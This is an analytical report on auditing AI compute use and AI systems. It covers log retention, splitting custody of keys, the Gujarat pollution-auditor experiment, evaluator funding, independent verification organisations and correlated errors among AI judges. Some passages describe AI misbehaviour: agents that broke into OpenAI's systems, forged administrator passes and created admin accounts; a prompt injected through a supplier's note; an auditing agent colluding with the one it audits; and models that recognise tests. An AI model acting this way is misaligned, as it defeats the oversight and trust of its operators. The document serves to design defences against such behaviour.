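Without a deadline, an operator could investigate a mismatch indefinitely. The IAEA's model agreement has a comparable sequence. The agency can ask a state to clarify a report and can seek a special inspection. If it still can't verify that no nuclear material has gone missing, its board may report the matter to the United Nations Security Council without having to prove that the state built a bomb.

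The two sides also need to agree on how many faults are normal. Suppose one honest record in 10,000 fails its check. With 3,000 samples a month, an honest operator has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure. If the regulator accused an operator only after three failures, it would wrongly accuse an honest one in about 0.4 per cent of months. But it would have only about a 64 per cent chance of catching an operator that broke the rules in 0.1 per cent of its work, compared with 95 per cent if a single failure were enough. To restore the 95 per cent chance, the regulator could check about 7,000 samples a month and accuse after four failures.

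Investigating every failure and using the threshold only for accusations would be cheaper. At this fault rate, 3,000 samples a month would produce three or four false alarms a year. The regulator should also add up failures over the year, since an operator that knew the monthly limit could keep its cheating just below it.

Ordinary security work can destroy the evidence these stages need. When OpenAI discovered on 19 and 20 July that agents had compromised its systems, its staff wiped affected machines and began rebuilding the cluster, which was sensible because the agents still had access. A retention rule should allow such repairs but require the operator to copy the storage first and give a hash of the copy to an outsider.

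Records also need accurate times. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from moments when an agent had looked up the time. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. An error that large could make a job run on 30 June appear to have run in July.

### When the custodian fails

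Intruders can also break into an outside custodian's systems, and the July incident shows how hard it can be to end a break-in. Agents copied the key that Artifactory used to sign access passes and used it to forge an administrator's pass. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found signing-key material and forging code that earlier agents had left in a part of the store open to anonymous readers, and made themselves a new pass. OpenAI's staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A custodian should therefore keep its signing key away from the machine that stores the records and be able to replace the key quickly.

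Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that a leaked key undermines every fact its owner vouches for. His design limits the damage by relying on several independent sources, and a regulator could divide custody in the same way. One custodian could hold the hashes, another the power readings and a third the encrypted job log. Someone who broke into one custodian's records could then falsify only part of the evidence, and the other parts might expose the change.

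Dividing the key to the job log protects against both theft and loss, but the number of holders needed to recover it matters. Suppose each of five holders has a 5 per cent chance of giving its share to an intruder and a separate 5 per cent chance of losing it:

| Holders needed to recover the key | Chance that an intruder gets the key | Chance that the key is lost |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 23% | Less than 0.0001% |
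| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Five of five | Less than 0.0001% | 23% |

These figures apply only if the holders fail independently. Five companies that keep their shares with the same cloud provider could all fail on the same day.

A government can cause the same problem with a court order demanding that a custodian hand over a foreign operator's records or destroy evidence against a domestic one. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone their own. If three of five shares recover the key, no country should have power over three holders, because it could then read the log, or make it unreadable to everyone else by ordering them to destroy their shares. Allied governments could still act together. Holders in five countries may also take weeks to answer a request, which would use up much of a 90-day limit.

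A custodian may also favor the operator without any order or break-in, for example by accepting a late record or overlooking a gap to keep its contract. Dividing the records among five custodians does little to prevent this if the operator hires all five.

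## Does it matter who appoints and pays the auditor?

An operator that hires its own custodians and auditors can replace strict ones with lenient ones. In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid credit rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Factories in western India provide experimental evidence on whether a different arrangement works better.

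### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to send its environmental regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year and samples the waste water and chimney gas. The rules let the regulator disqualify auditors who cheated, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running. But the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee, typically about 24,000 rupees ($480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

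Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240, the control group, under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
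- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which on average covered the work and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the fund paid according to accuracy, as judged by the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

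Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. For dust in chimney gas, the auditors had reported 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent. The auditors had also placed 73 per cent of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent in the repeat measurements. Many auditors appear to have written down numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

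Across all pollutants, auditors of control plants reported 29 percentage points more readings within the limits than the colleges did. Under the new system the gap was 5 points, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported fewer plants as compliant under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms.

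The plants under the new system then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below that of the control group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

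The regulator's penalties probably explain why honest audits changed the behaviour of the most polluting plants. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases. It did so in under 10 per cent of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

### Which part of the reform worked?

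The experiment can't separate the effects of the reform's parts, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There is some evidence that the accuracy payments had an effect. When they began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. But no group had the rest of the reform without the payments, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. The repeat readings may also have had their own effect. Audit firms that had recently had a client checked became more accurate at control plants, perhaps because they realised that those plants could be checked too.

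Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have helped, since an unchecked auditor can keep the extra money or return some of it to the plant. Random assignment alone wouldn't have been enough either if the fee were still too low to cover the sampling. The results from Gujarat are not evidence that a central fund would work on its own.

### From chimneys to chips

For the June claim, a regulator could copy the whole package, drawing an auditor at random from an approved list and paying it from a fee on all operators. Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 records against model M's hash and a second auditor repeats 600 of those checks, chosen at random. If the first auditor had wrongly passed 30 records, the second would have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If the first had wrongly passed only one, the chance would be 20 per cent.

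In Gujarat, the second team could return to the same chimney and take a fresh sample. Measurements of AI infrastructure from a past month can't be repeated, so a second auditor needs the original records and a commitment to them that would reveal later changes. Even then, both auditors would pass records that were false from the start.

Other conditions in Gujarat also favoured the reform. The state had numerical limits on pollution and standard ways to measure it. Checking whether a file has M's hash is equally clear-cut, but judging whether M is safe is not. The regulator was also willing to use its powers. In the year before the study, it had utilities disconnected at about one in ten of the plants. A treaty partner has no such power over a foreign operator.

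Gujarat also had more auditors, with 42 firms in the first year, many of them competing on price, whereas only a few organisations can examine an advanced AI system. Duflo and colleagues think that reputation matters more to auditors in a market with few firms, but that recent American experience shows it isn't enough without oversight. They also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning a client's books is expensive. Longer assignments would probably suit data centres too, because an auditor first has to understand how the operator schedules jobs and connects its machines.

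The researchers followed the reform for only two years and warn that the people repeating the readings might eventually collude with the auditors. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. The strongest reason to expect something similar in AI is that an auditor that needs repeat business from the operator has the same incentive to please it.

An independent auditor is of little use if the operator can avoid the audit, and the reform made no clear difference to how many plants did so. About 30 per cent submitted no report in a given year, although the law allowed the regulator to close a plant for it.

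### How AI evaluators get money and access

In late 2026 most AI companies could still decide whether to admit an outside evaluator. The best-known evaluators include METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test what AI models can do and look for dangerous behaviour. According to CNBC (2026), most organisations in this field are small non-profits. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

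Other evaluators depend on customers or investors. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that builds tests of how models perform on industry tasks, raised $40 million in August. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to place staff from Accenture's AI business, Faculty, inside Anthropic. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in keeping Anthropic as a client, whatever its staff find there. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding such work and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

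Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor also has to worry about how an unfavourable report would affect its future business. If two AI companies each provide half of an evaluator's income, a report that offends one of them could cost the evaluator half its budget. An auditor in Gujarat with a dozen clients would have lost far less by offending one.

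An evaluator funded by donations avoids that problem but still needs the company's permission for access. Kalkar and colleagues write that companies have given evaluators limited access to their models and very little time. Anthropic has promised evaluators "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which the paper calls vague. Because these arrangements are voluntary, a company can generally end them by not renewing them. It can also keep working with an evaluator but restrict what the evaluator sees, as OpenAI could have done by refusing to give METR and Redwood Research the additional transcripts.

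### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on a company's employees, who know where the records are and what they mean. In October 2026 three former OpenAI employees who had worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, publicly accused the company of having just fired them on pretexts. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes Korbak as the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face investigation.

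Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed that access for work and later couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

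OpenAI rejects their account. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement from the company's research leaders. They said an investigation had found that all three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described. They denied that OpenAI had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. The company also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

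OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private, and its statement did not describe the violations, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that the former employees urged OpenAI in an open letter to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI said it supported that and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

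The dispute could make evaluation harder even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who isn't sure which facts are safe to share will probably share fewer. A written agreement on what the evaluator may see and whom it may ask would protect honest employees and make a real leak easier to identify.

### Independent verification organisations

One proposal would take these decisions away from companies. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. The policy non-profit Fathom introduced the idea in June 2025 and has since helped draft a bill in Congress that includes it, and several American states have passed laws on such bodies. Kalkar and colleagues' paper, from November 2026, sets out in detail how the system could work. They propose dividing the tasks among several institutions:

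| Task | Who would do it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who may evaluate | A designation and oversight body | It performs no evaluations, and it can revoke a designation |
| Choose and pay the evaluator | A fund administrator | Companies pay compulsory fees but have no role in governing the fund |
| Settle disputes over access | An arbitration authority | Its decisions bind both sides |
| Settle disputes over findings | A panel of other licensed evaluators | The panel took no part in the original work, and a protected reserve pays for it |
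| Decide what happens to the company | Regulators and courts | They treat the findings as evidence, not as a verdict |

All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and each also has a post at either Humane Intelligence PBC or Civitaas Insights. Those organisations might gain from a law that required more evaluations. Two of them also run a project that develops evaluation methods of the kind the paper recommends.

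To check the June claim under this system, an evaluator would first submit a plan stating the exact question, the version of M, the methods it would use and the evidence it needs, such as job logs and attestation reports. A committee would choose among the technically adequate plans, comparing prices only at that stage. The operator could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills, but could not pick a replacement. If the operator refused to hand over its power readings, it would have to propose an alternative, and the arbitration authority would decide. If the readings didn't exist, the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient, so the operator couldn't pass by withholding them.

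The compulsory fund has precedents. American listed companies pay fees to the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies help pay for the government's review of their medicines. A voluntary trust is weaker. Meta put $130 million into one for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, but the board still relies on Meta to add money.

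The proposal allows competitive bidding, whereas auditors in the Gujarat reform could not choose their plants. It also pays evaluators for completing stages of the work, without the accuracy bonus used in Gujarat. Kalkar and colleagues rightly rule out paying more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. A bonus for agreeing with a repeat check would reward neither, and Gujarat offers some evidence that such a bonus helps.

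*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a July 2026 paper by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, argues for certificates that buyers and investors could use to compare AI systems. It cites a survey of 56 people in venture capital, of whom 73 per cent thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. A trusted certificate could help these investors, but if it also made a product easier to sell, companies would have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, as banks did with credit ratings. Certification would therefore need the same separation, with a body other than the paying company choosing the certifier.

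### Too few evaluators, and too many secrets

Random assignment helps little if few organisations can do the work. If only three could check the June records and one had a conflict of interest, the regulator would be choosing between two. Kalkar and colleagues propose professional certificates, grants for new organisations, and joint teams where no single evaluator has all the skills. They would phase in the requirements as the field grows, since most of the institutions they describe either don't exist yet or have no mandate for this work.

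The shortage also makes secrets harder to protect, because the same few people may examine several competitors. Under the proposal, the oversight body would check evaluators' security, and evaluators would do sensitive work in controlled environments that restrict copying. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, while the public would get a statement of the scope, result and limitations. An evaluator that mishandled secrets could lose its licence and face legal action. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has established how much protection is enough. These measures may satisfy a company that trusts the local courts, but rival states would probably want something closer to Cankaya's sealed room.

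### Cost and box-ticking

The Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefit at $7,300. AI evaluations need scarcer skills and will cost more, but the sums are small for the largest companies. METR's $71 million is less than 1 per cent of $10 billion, and leading AI companies have raised tens of billions. Smaller companies could struggle to pay, so Kalkar and colleagues suggest a sliding scale of fees and would require evaluation only where the use is risky enough. For example, a model might need an evaluation if it screens job applicants but not if it drafts emails.

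Compulsory audits can also become a formality. Kalkar and colleagues worry that a profitable industry would reduce evaluation to standard checklists. They want separate institutions to test whether each method measures what it is supposed to measure, and they want evaluators to say when no reliable method exists. Evaluators could also be given unmarked test cases, such as ten records with a wrong hash among the 3,000 from June.

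A genuine result can also go out of date. The paper says leading AI companies release a new model about every two months and argues that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined. Behaviour on the day of the test may also be unusual. In Gujarat, plant operators knew when the auditor was coming and could turn on pollution controls for the visit. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, and therefore want monitoring to continue after release.

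### Who could capture the auditors?

Changing who pays doesn't remove every reason for leniency. Many evaluators know AI companies' employees socially and professionally and share their views about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues would remove evaluators from cases where they or close relatives own shares in the company, and would ban IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. An evaluator hoping for a job at the company would still have a reason to please it. Making evaluators wait before joining a company they had assessed would help, but it might discourage people from entering a field that is already short of people.

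Companies could also try to influence the body that licenses evaluators. The proposal places the fund under that body, so anyone who gained control of both could decide who qualifies and who gets work. The researchers want the fund to have its own governance, a yearly outside audit, and a budget approved by a public body. The licensing body could be a government agency or a non-profit. An agency has clearer legal powers, but a new administration might cut its budget or replace its leaders. Kalkar and colleagues say political and ideological bias is harder to detect than a financial conflict, and leave how to control it to further research.

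## How can the independence of an audit be graded?

An auditor that a regulator appoints and pays may still use the operator's AI model to search the operator's logs. It will then probably overlook much of what that model overlooked, and an engineer who edits the logs can mislead it. Professional codes ask whether people or money compromise the auditor, and expect a yes or a no. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, a September 2026 paper, Mohamed Chahine Ghanem and Baidaa Al-Bander propose grading three properties from 0 to 3:

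- P, for "principal", is about who controls the auditor.
- S, for "substrate", is about the technical components that the auditor's AI shares with the audited system, such as the model, the filters around it and the software that connects it to data.
- E, for "evidence", is about the kinds of tampering that the records would reveal.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's own auditor gets 0 if it relies on the audited system's account of itself.

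### The rubric

| Grade | P: who controls the auditor | S: what the auditor's AI shares | E: what the evidence consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model and version, prompts, filters, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, but with a different version of the model | Ordinary logs that the provider controls |
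| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud company; the model family, vendor and tools differ | Signed records in a Merkle-tree log whose roots outside witnesses co-sign |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component; the auditor also uses fixed-rule checks that anyone can repeat, and its own route to the data | As for grade 2, but hardware-attested software produces the records |

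Grade 1 evidence reveals an agent's edits, and grade 2 also reveals later changes by the operator or the provider. Grade 3 makes it harder for the provider to fabricate the record from the start. A zero-knowledge proof of the model's output could replace attestation once such proofs are practical for the largest models.

Two rules stop an auditor from claiming too much. If either side won't disclose its components, S can't exceed 1. E is the lowest grade among the records that the conclusion depends on, so no number of attested records can make up for an essential one that the operator could have rewritten.

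The idea that independence has several parts is older than AI auditing. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a 1993 report on the Space Shuttle's software, distinguished technical, managerial and financial independence. It also recommended that a checking team using the same tools as the developer test those tools, in case they hid errors. Ghanem and Al-Bander add a grade for evidence and extend the concern about shared tools to AI models.

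### Auditors that make the same mistakes

The S grade is about how often two checkers miss the same fault. Suppose the audited system misses a fault with probability p_A and the auditor misses it with probability p_B. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it with probability p_A × p_B. If their mistakes tend to coincide, the probability is higher:

P(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

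Here ρ is the correlation between the system's mistakes and the auditor's. If each misses 10 per cent of faults, the share missed by both is 1 per cent when ρ is 0, 5.5 per cent when ρ is 0.5, and 10 per cent when ρ is 1, in which case the auditor catches nothing that the system missed.

Hiring more auditors of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If n auditors make mistakes with correlation ρ, their combined opinion is worth that of

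n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven families. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8 per cent. Nine models with independent errors would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

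Kohli concluded that the nine judges were worth about two independent votes. Setting 9/(1 + 8ρ) equal to 2 gives a correlation of ρ ≈ 0.44, the figure that Ghanem and Al-Bander use. Kohli measured a slightly lower correlation, 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.18 votes.

### Does a different vendor help?

Under the rubric, an auditor can raise S from 0 to 2 by switching to another company's model and tools. The evidence is mixed on whether this makes the auditor's mistakes more independent. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling data for e-commerce, reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In Kohli's main test, the two correlations were much closer, at about 0.44 and 0.39. The most similar pair, at 0.60, came from different companies and consisted of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

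Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

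The correlation between a leading model and a small model with public weights was only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. Its majority vote was only slightly more accurate, at 91.5 per cent instead of 90.0, because the small models made many more mistakes. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3 per cent. An auditor looking for a different opinion may therefore learn more from a less similar model than from another leading one, but will also have more false alarms to investigate.

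These experiments tested models on judging text, and nobody has shown that the same correlations hold when models audit other systems.

### Is there a limit to what more auditors can find?

A hidden instruction that deceives one copy of a model may deceive every copy. Ghanem and Al-Bander represent this with a method from reliability engineering. With probability γ, a shared component makes every reviewer miss the fault. Otherwise, each reviewer misses it independently with probability q. The chance that k reviewers all miss it is

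γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

Adding reviewers shrinks only the term that contains q, so the chance that all of them miss a fault never falls below γ. If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of faults and ρ is 0.44, γ is 4.6 per cent. Two reviewers would then both miss 4.9 per cent of faults, and nine reviewers would all miss 4.6 per cent. Two fully independent reviewers would both miss only 1 per cent.

On these figures, about 46 per cent of a reviewer's misses have a shared cause. In IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, the expected share is about 0.5 to 5 per cent for electronics of diverse designs.

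Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that the 4.6 per cent floor is only an upper limit. Reviewers with no shared component can also make correlated mistakes, because some faults are harder to find than others. A model in which faults vary in difficulty gives the same results for one and two reviewers, but it has no floor, and nine reviewers would together miss only 0.94 per cent of faults.

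Kohli's results allow a rough test of the two explanations. The nine models were wrong 32 per cent of the time on average. With a correlation of 0.39, the shared-component model predicts that all nine would fail on about 16 per cent of the questions, while the difficulty model predicts about 5 per cent. The observed figure was 5.1 per cent, which supports the difficulty model for that test. However, an attack on one model family could still put a floor under the joint failure rate of auditors that all use it.

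### The procurement agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their scheme to the procurement agent mentioned earlier, which matches invoices with purchase orders and flags exceptions. They consider four faults:

- Hidden instruction: a supplier's note tells the agent to suppress an exception.
- Duplicate invoice: a supplier sends the same invoice twice with different payee details.
- Rewritten log: an operator changes the list of exceptions afterwards.
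- Secret coordination: the audited agent and an auditing agent conspire to hide a finding.

In the weakest arrangement, the agent writes a monthly statement about its own controls. This arrangement scores 0 on P, S and E. In an internal audit, the company's audit team runs a second agent from the same model family on the provider's logs. This scores 1 on P, 0 on S and 1 on E, so the overall grade is still 0.

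In the strongest of the three main arrangements, an outside firm repeats the matching with another vendor's model and a fixed-rule program. The procurement agent runs in a trusted execution environment, signs its actions and records them in a witnessed log. This arrangement scores (2, 3, 3), or grade 2, because the company still hires and pays the firm.

The researchers then model the chance that an audit finds and reports a fault that the agent missed. They multiply two probabilities:

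- The auditor catches the fault in 9.9, 29.0, 50.9 or 85.9 per cent of cases, for S grades 0 to 3. They calculated these rates from assumptions about how many misses have a shared cause.
- Someone reports the finding with probability 0, 0.6, 0.9 or 1, for P grades 0 to 3.

The result is zero if the evidence is too weak to reveal the fault. Finding a hidden instruction or a duplicate invoice is assumed to require at least E = 1, and finding either of the other two faults at least E = 2. For example, the internal audit finds and reports a hidden instruction in 0.6 × 9.9 = 5.9 per cent of cases. The S rates have two exceptions: the fixed-rule program always finds a duplicate invoice, and a witnessed log always reveals a rewrite.

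| Arrangement | P, S, E | Grade | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own statement | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed log | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, independent technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
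| Regulator's auditor, independent technology, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, independent technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from inputs they chose, not from real audits, and they warn against quoting the results as expected detection rates. When they varied two of the inputs over a plausible range, the internal audit's figure, originally 5.9 per cent, ranged from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. The outside firm's figure would fall from 77.3 to 45.8 per cent if the top S grade helped only with faults that a fixed-rule program can settle.

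The difference between S = 1 and S = 2 looks particularly uncertain. With Kohli's correlations and the same 10 per cent miss rate, an auditor with a different model from the same family (S = 1) would catch about 51 per cent of the faults the system missed, and one with a model from another family (S = 2) about 55 per cent. Ghanem and Al-Bander's figures for those two grades are 29 and 51 per cent.

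The model more reliably supports the qualitative point that, in the internal audit, an operator who rewrites an ordinary log leaves no evidence in it for a second agent to find. A better model wouldn't change that, although a colleague might still report the operator.

### Why take the lowest grade?

Someone who wants an undeserved pass needs to defeat only one part of the audit. A bribed auditor can sign a false report however good the evidence is, and an honest auditor can't reach a sound conclusion from forged records. Averaging the scores would hide such a weakness. For example, a regulator's auditor that uses the audited model to examine self-reported logs scores (3, 0, 0), which averages 1 even though two of the three scores are 0.

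However, taking the minimum assumes that a 2 for P means about as much as a 2 for S or E, which the rubric doesn't establish. The grades are ordinal, so a higher number is better but the distance between numbers has no fixed size. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, explain that the median or the minimum is a legitimate summary of values on one common ordinal scale, but the mean isn't. They treat separate scales as a different case because each can be relabelled on its own.

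P, S and E are separate scales. An audit with (3, 2, 2) and another with (2, 3, 3) both get grade 2. If the rubric's designers split P = 1 into two levels, to distinguish internal teams that report to the board from those that don't, every higher P grade moves up by one. The audits become (4, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 3), and their overall grades are now 2 and 3, although neither audit has changed.

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this problem, and their model contains an example of it. They provisionally suggest requiring at least (2, 2, 2) for high-risk systems. An audit that just meets this requirement has a 45.8 per cent chance of detecting the hardest of the four faults, while the internal team with (1, 3, 3) fails the requirement but has a 51.6 per cent chance of detecting the same fault.

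They also compared the minimum with other ways of combining the grades, across all 64 possible combinations. They rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1 and compared it with the modelled chance of detecting the hardest fault:

| Way of combining the grades | Combinations it rates too high | Combinations it rates too low |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Mean | 92.2% | 4.7% |
| Product, P × S × E | 15.6% | 34.4% |

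The mean is a poor choice if overconfidence is the main danger. The product overstates less often than the minimum and ranks the combinations slightly better, but a reader can't tell from a product of 4 which part of the audit is weak. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the minimum partly because it is easy to read.

I think it would be better to publish all three grades and set a separate requirement for each. In the model, the chance that an audit with grade 1 detects the hardest fault ranges from zero to 51.6 per cent, so a single number leaves out too much. The American standards agency NIST made a similar change to its rules for online identity, which once used one assurance level for both checking who a person is and securing their login. The newer version separates the two, so an agency can require a secure login without collecting identity documents it doesn't need.

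Separate requirements still need calibration. The suggested minimum for safety-critical systems, (3, 2, 3), performs worse in the model than (2, 3, 2), at 50.9 against 77.3 per cent. The top evidence grade (E = 3) makes no difference to detecting any of the four faults. It would matter if the provider might fabricate records from the start, because no audit with E below 3 could detect that fault in the model.

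### Human auditors and other gaps

S compares AI components, so a person who repeats a check by hand shares none with the audited system and counts as grade 3 for that check. But people can also miss the same difficult cases. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that 27 programs written separately by different programmers to the same specification failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth about four to six independent ones, which is better than the result for the nine models.

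The detection model leaves out the faults that human auditors find themselves. In the model, a human team affects only the chance that someone reports what the auditing agent finds, so the 5.9 per cent figure doesn't apply to a team that also opens invoices and telephones suppliers.

The model has no penalty for false alarms either. An agent that flagged every invoice would find every fault but would be useless to the people investigating. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish their false-alarm rate with their detection rate, wherever someone has measured both.

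The three grades also don't show whether the auditor asked the right question, how much of the system it could examine, or how much the records cover. They don't account for the drawbacks of keeping auditors at a distance either. The United States Air Force told the National Academies' committee that developers received findings later when the checking team was further removed from them.

Certisyn, the verification company whose coverage figures appeared earlier, is the only outside organisation known to have applied the scheme. It gave itself P = 2 and E = 2. Because this was a self-assessment, Ghanem and Al-Bander treat it only as a worked example. To test whether the grades predict anything, they propose inserting known faults into test agents and measuring how often auditors at each S grade find them.

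### Grading the June audit

Suppose the operator's compliance team checks whether the 1,000 chips ran only model M. The team reports to the manager who runs the chips, and it uses an agent built on M, with the operator's usual tools, to search the ordinary job logs. The grades are (1, 0, 1), for an overall grade of 0. If M also schedules the jobs, a misleading job description could deceive it both when it schedules the job and when it searches the logs.

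In a stronger arrangement, the regulator appoints an auditor, pays it from a fee on all operators and gives it a legal right to the records. That makes P = 3. The auditor fetches the job records directly from a witnessed log and compares each model hash with M's, using a short program that anyone can rerun. The auditor uses no AI for this, so S = 3. Attested software on the operator's servers writes and signs the job records, so E = 3 for those records.

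The claim that the chips ran *only* M also depends on a complete list of the chips. If that list is the operator's own statement, it gets E = 0, and so does the whole audit. If the auditor instead counted the chips itself, signed the result and entered it in the witnessed log, the list would get E = 2 and the audit would be (3, 3, 2). Without the signature and log entry, the auditor's count would get E = 0, which seems too harsh for an inspector's direct observation.

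The E grade for the job records also assumes that the operator hasn't used its physical access to the servers to forge attestation reports. If the regulator considers that a realistic threat, it should treat those records as grade 2.

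## What do laws and voluntary agreements require?

In December 2026, an operator could comply with every law and agreement described here and remain the only custodian of its records. Most of these rules apply to companies that develop the largest AI models, and cover safety plans, tests and incidents. None requires a record of which model ran on which chip. The operator in the June example would therefore have few duties unless it had also developed M. The regulator would need a separate licence or treaty to restrict the chips to M.

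| Rule | What the company must measure or report | Who measures | Who keeps the record | Who appoints and pays the checker | Access and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risks and its plan for managing them | The developer; an outside auditor checks yearly from 2028 | The developer | Probably the developer, which must obtain the audit | The Act has rules on access, retention and publication |
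| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing; they regulate auditors | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Only registered auditors may work |
| New York RAISE Act | Its safety plan, and serious incidents within 72 hours | The developer | The developer; a state office receives reports | No outside audit | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
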